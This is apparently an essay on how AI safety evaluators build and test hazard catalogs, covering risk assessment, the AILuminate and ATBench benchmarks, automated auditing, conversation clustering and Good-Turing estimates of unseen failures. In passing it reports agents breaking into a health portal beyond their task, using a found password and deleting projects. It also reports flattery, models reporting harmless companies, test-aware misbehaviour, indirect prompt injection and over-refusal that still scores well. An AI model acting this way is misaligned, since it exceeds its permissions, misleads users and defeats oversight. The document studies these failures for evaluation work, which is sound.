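Evaluators can use a catalog entry to think of hazards that it doesn't describe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds this idea into probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace. The method traces how a harm could come about, step by step, and estimates its likelihood and severity. In the AI version, assessors start with four aspects of a system: what it can do, what it knows, what it can connect to, and which parts of society it could affect. They divide these into narrower topics until they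 reach individual hazards.

The framework lists some hazards only as illustrations, so assessors have to add their own. One suggested source is ATT&CK. For example, an assessor might start from ATT&CK's Phishing technique, think of an AI that writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim, and file that hazard under the system's knowledge of psychology.

Assessors then ask the same questions about each aspect. They consider what could go wrong if one ability rose to its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They also look for harm from a system doing something too well or doing it badly. Wisakanto and colleagues are particularly concerned about combinations, such as a system that plans well but understands the side effects of its plans poorly. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal fits this description, since it was good at finding a way to the data and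 bad at recognising that it should stop, though this is much easier to see afterwards.

The phishing example keeps the attacker from the original entry, so an evaluator who wants to find other kinds of hazard has to remove the attacker. For example, ATT&CK's Valid Accounts entry describes intruders who log in with stolen credentials. An evaluator who asks how that could happen without an intruder can come up with an agent that finds a password while fixing a bug and decides to use it. At least one coding agent has done something similar.

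An imagined hazard comes with no evidence that it ever happens, and a few people can think of more hazards than anyone could test. Wisakanto and colleagues knowingly give up depth for breadth, and they ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in coarse bands instead of giving exact figures. Evaluators can use these bands to decide what to test next, but should not treat them as measurements.

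### Starting from incidents and expert advice

Incidents provide some of the missing evidence, and the 33 types of coding-agent failure came partly from them. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) took a first list of risks from five expert guides, written by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations, then searched two public incident databases for risks the guides had missed. A keyword search found about 250 incidents, 90 of them relevant, and most of those fitted the guides' categories.

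The guides may have been thorough, but the six final categories are also so broad that most incidents would fit one of them. "Relationship", for example, covers risks to a child's relationships with other people or with AI. A chatbot's failure to notice a child's hint about abuse at home would probably fit too, but nothing in the list would prompt an evaluator to write a test for it. Kong also points out that the databases often describe extreme cases, so everyday harm may be missing from them.

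Kong tested only the education category. Thirteen of its incidents involved someone talking to an AI system, and a small language model turned each into five harmful requests. Kong added 65 harmless requests and gave all 130 to three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for detecting unsafe messages. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests. All three accepted a request to find the answers to science questions before an exam.

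This is a good example of a missing category, because Meta trained the two newer filters on a list of hazards from MLCommons that doesn't include cheating. The example doesn't settle whether a filter should block a pupil who wants to cheat, and Kong wants educators to help define what counts as unsafe.

The old assumption that users mean harm also returned when Kong turned the incidents into test items. Kong told the language model to write requests that showed harmful intent and to avoid benign questions. Eleven of the 65 requests concern inaccurate knowledge, but the test can hardly represent a well-meaning pupil who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer. Evaluators who build a test from incidents should compare the finished items with the original reports, because the items may leave out the kinds of people those reports describe.

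### Writing a new list from many old ones

MLCommons did this on a much larger scale. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a ten-week review of more than 25 taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets and at least ten sets of community guidelines. They also interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They concluded that no existing taxonomy suited their benchmark and wrote their own, with 13 categories, seven of which had tests. A hazard qualified if it involved something widely recognised as illegal or posed a particularly high risk to society or individuals.

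Version 1.0 of the benchmark, now called AILuminate, has 12 categories because elections became part of "specialized advice". Its official test has 1,000 prompts per category. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In June 2026 MLCommons still listed the same 12 categories, and each test item was still one prompt and one reply.

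Comparing existing lists helps an evaluator find entries that some of them lack, but it can't supply an entry that all of them lack. Vidgen and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 17 others and reported that it had similar categories. Agreement with other lists makes a taxonomy easier to adopt, but it may also mean that they share gaps. The table applies Ghosh and colleagues' version 1.0 definitions to five kinds of failure.

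| Failure | Likely result under AILuminate's rules |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice with a warning to consult a doctor | acceptable, because graders check for the warning and ignore accuracy |
| Flattery that feeds a user's anger | acceptable, unless the reply also breaks another rule, such as by encouraging violence |
| Repeated diet tips to someone with an eating disorder | each tip probably acceptable, because graders see one reply at a time |
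| Ignoring a child's hint about abuse | acceptable, because the reply doesn't encourage or enable anything harmful |
| An agent breaking into a server to finish its task | not tested, because the benchmark covers only chat |

So the new list kept most of the gaps in the moderation rules it drew on. The eating-disorder case is a partial exception. AILuminate's definition of self-harm includes disordered eating, but the format of the test hides the failure.

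A chatbot that refused every request could also get the top grade. MLCommons acknowledges in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid all hazardous behaviour while producing nothing useful, but considers this an outlier.

The labels can also be wrong. Graders decide whether a reply breaks any of the rules, but the benchmark counts every failure under the rule the prompt was testing. If a prompt about hate leads a chatbot to reveal someone's home address, the benchmark counts a hate failure. The overall score is still correct, but a developer who reads the breakdown would work on hate instead of privacy.

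*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) matches AILuminate's hazards to the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its table has no entry for loss of control, one of the four main risks in the code. It also pairs the code's "cyber offence" with intellectual property and privacy, although AILuminate puts hacking under nonviolent crimes. This suggests that matching one list to another can introduce errors.

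### Principles for agents

MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* now lists an agentic branch of AILuminate beside the one for chatbots. An early MLCommons draft of such a test, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), is organised by principles instead of risks. Because a principle specifies what the agent should do, any departure from it counts as a failure, even one that nobody thought to include in a list of hazards.

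For example, one principle requires an agent to stay within its intended task. The Medicare agent violated this principle when it broke into a health portal while researching public spending, and an evaluator would not have needed a catalog entry for that specific behavior to identify the failure. Another principle requires the user's consent before an action with significant or irreversible consequences, which would cover many of the cases where users reported that coding agents had deleted their projects.

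I think this is the most promising of MLCommons' changes, but someone still has to choose the situations and write test items for a principle. Under the draft, MLCommons would also build a test of an agent's boundaries only after agents had shown that they could do the task, and a test of resistance to attack only after that. This order saves money, but people may already be using an agent for a task that has no boundary test. In the draft, McGregor and colleagues report real results only for the lowest level of the ladder, on tasks such as booking flights, and illustrate the higher levels with fictional products.

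### Giving one failure several labels

If a catalog allows only one label per failure, the evaluator has to choose which fact about the failure to record. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate labels: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong, and what harm resulted. The labels have 8, 14 and 10 categories respectively, so 32 definitions can describe 1,120 combinations.

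On these axes, an evaluator could label the Medicare breach as an internal failure of the agent, an over-privileged action, and harm to a system's security. If another agent broke into the same portal because of hidden instructions on a web page, the last two labels would stay the same, but the source would change from an internal failure to indirect prompt injection. ATT&CK's Exploit Public-Facing Application technique would describe both break-ins equally well, although they need different remedies.

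Extra labels are useful only if people or models can apply them reliably. ATBench tests how well AI models label 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, 497 of them unsafe. Its scores therefore don't measure how safely agents behave. GPT-5.4 correctly judged 73.7% of the records as safe or unsafe. For the unsafe ones, it identified the source of the risk 33.6% of the time, the harm 30.2% and the type of failure 13.5%. Random guessing among the 14 failure types would be right about 7% of the time.

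People also find the types of failure hard to label. Human annotators agreed on them only 67.3% of the time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the definitions are close in meaning. Five reviewers checked the whole dataset and made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, across 129 of the unsafe records. Each record also gets only one main label per axis, which loses information when a failure has two causes.

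The axes also have gaps. Seven of the eight sources of risk lie outside the model, in its users, the material it reads or its tools. The eighth covers everything that starts inside the model, from a hallucination to a misunderstanding of the task. Biased reasoning and recklessness would both fall into that one category, so an evaluator would lose Anthropic's distinction between them when it was most needed.

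The researchers also generated the records from the taxonomy, so they did not deliberately include any failures outside it. An evaluator could learn more by classifying real incidents on each axis, with "none of these" as an option.

### Searching without a list

Evaluators can also look at behaviour first and name the failures afterwards. In automated auditing, one AI model plays the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and follows up on anything odd. Another model then reads the transcripts and flags the worrying ones for people to check.

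Anthropic released an auditing tool of this kind, called Petri, in October 2025. In early trials, Anthropic's researchers noticed models trying to report misconduct at the fictional companies the models worked for, so they wrote more scenarios to explore this. Some models tried to report a company even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, a behavior that few hazard lists would have led anyone to test for.

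Evaluators can also find unlisted failures by clustering real conversations. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and people examine the groups they didn't expect. In 2024 Anthropic used a clustering system called Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a filter that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the network, which was visible only across many accounts.

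People can also search for failures without a fixed list. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering update to GPT-4o before its release, and the company found the Medicare breach by reviewing what its agents had done. A vague worry is easy to overrule when all the metrics look good, so evaluators need to decide in advance who will investigate a finding that no test covers and whether that person can delay a release.

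Open searches can also miss failures. The model that reads the transcripts relies on some criterion for what counts as worrying, and it may overlook the same things as the model it is judging. Clusters form around common behaviour, so a rare failure may never get its own. An auditor that seeks out failures can't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

### How much remains unseen?

Evaluators can use the Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, to help decide whether to keep searching for failures. The rule estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures seen.

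Suppose evaluators have collected 200 failures, and 12 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. If we picked one of the 200 at random and treated it as the last one found, its type would have been new only if no other failure shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200. If the evaluators collect another 50 failures in the same way, they should expect about three to be of types they haven't seen.

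Let *p* be the share of the search's failures that belong to a given type. The chance that the first *n* failures include none of this type and the next one is of this type is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing this over all types gives the chance that the next failure is of a new type. The average value of the Good-Turing estimate is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which makes very little difference when *n* is 200.

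The 6% is approximate. If another eight types appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%. The unseen 6% could consist of one type or a hundred, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing types are.

The estimate also depends on the categories. If evaluators sort the same 200 failures into six broad groups, like those in the child safety framework, every group will probably have several members. No type then appears only once, so the estimate falls to 0% and the search looks complete, even though nobody has discovered anything new. A large "out of scope" group, like the one in the OWASP incident data, can have the same effect if nobody sorts through it.

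The rule can't account for failures that the search can't trigger. For such a type of failure, *p* is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum however long the search continues. If evaluators send only single prompts, they will never see a failure that begins after 300 messages, but their estimate will still fall towards zero. The same happens if a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises all of theirs.

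So the 6% applies to the next failure from this search, which may be quite unlike the next failure in ordinary use. Evaluators can narrow the gap by randomly sampling real conversations, though they still have to recognise the failures in them.

Software testers have used the Good-Turing rule in fuzzing, in which a tool sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating a program's behaviours like species in an ecological survey and using the rule to estimate the chance that the next input would reveal a new behaviour.

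Many fuzzers choose new inputs based on what they have already found. Böhme and two colleagues reported in 2021 that the standard estimates then substantially understate the chance of further discoveries. Estimates for an AI auditor that follows up interesting leads are probably too low for the same reason. Evaluators could let the auditor explore freely, then base the estimate on a separate random sample collected by a fixed procedure.

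### The costs of new categories

Adding categories makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose a model fails 10% of the tests in each of 12 categories, and evaluators add a 13th category in which it fails 60%. Its average failure rate rises to about 14%, although the model hasn't changed.

Vidgen and colleagues planned for this problem by requiring anyone who publishes results from an outdated version of the MLCommons benchmark to declare those results obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. Researchers may publish new results from an old version only if they also report results from the newest one.

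A simpler remedy is to keep the old categories unchanged, report the new ones separately, and run the new tests on an older model as well. OpenAI did this when it added emotional reliance and mental health to its tests, so readers could still directly compare results in the older categories.

A company that writes its own hazard categories can also make its model look better than it is. It could leave out a hazard that the model handles badly, or split one that it handles well into several categories, and either would improve the average. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small safety filter, makes a related objection to home-made lists, which is that nobody can compare their verdicts across systems. The filter therefore takes its categories from AILuminate.

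Even so, its designers changed the standard by merging the 12 hazards into seven to get enough training examples for each. They also widened the advice category to include harms that AILuminate's definition leaves out. They published a table that maps the seven categories back to the original 12, so readers can at least see what they changed. That seems a reasonable compromise, although the mapping loses detail.

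A public standard can also be biased. Employees of AI companies help write the MLCommons benchmark, and MLCommons cites its open process and its use of several outside prompt suppliers as protection against bias. Evaluators who write their own categories can offer some protection by publishing them, along with the categories they considered and rejected, before they see any results.

That isn't possible with an open search, because the evaluators name the categories only after seeing the failures. They can instead give an unlabeled random sample of the failures to someone with no stake in the result. If that person sorts them into very different groups, the evaluators should publish both groupings.
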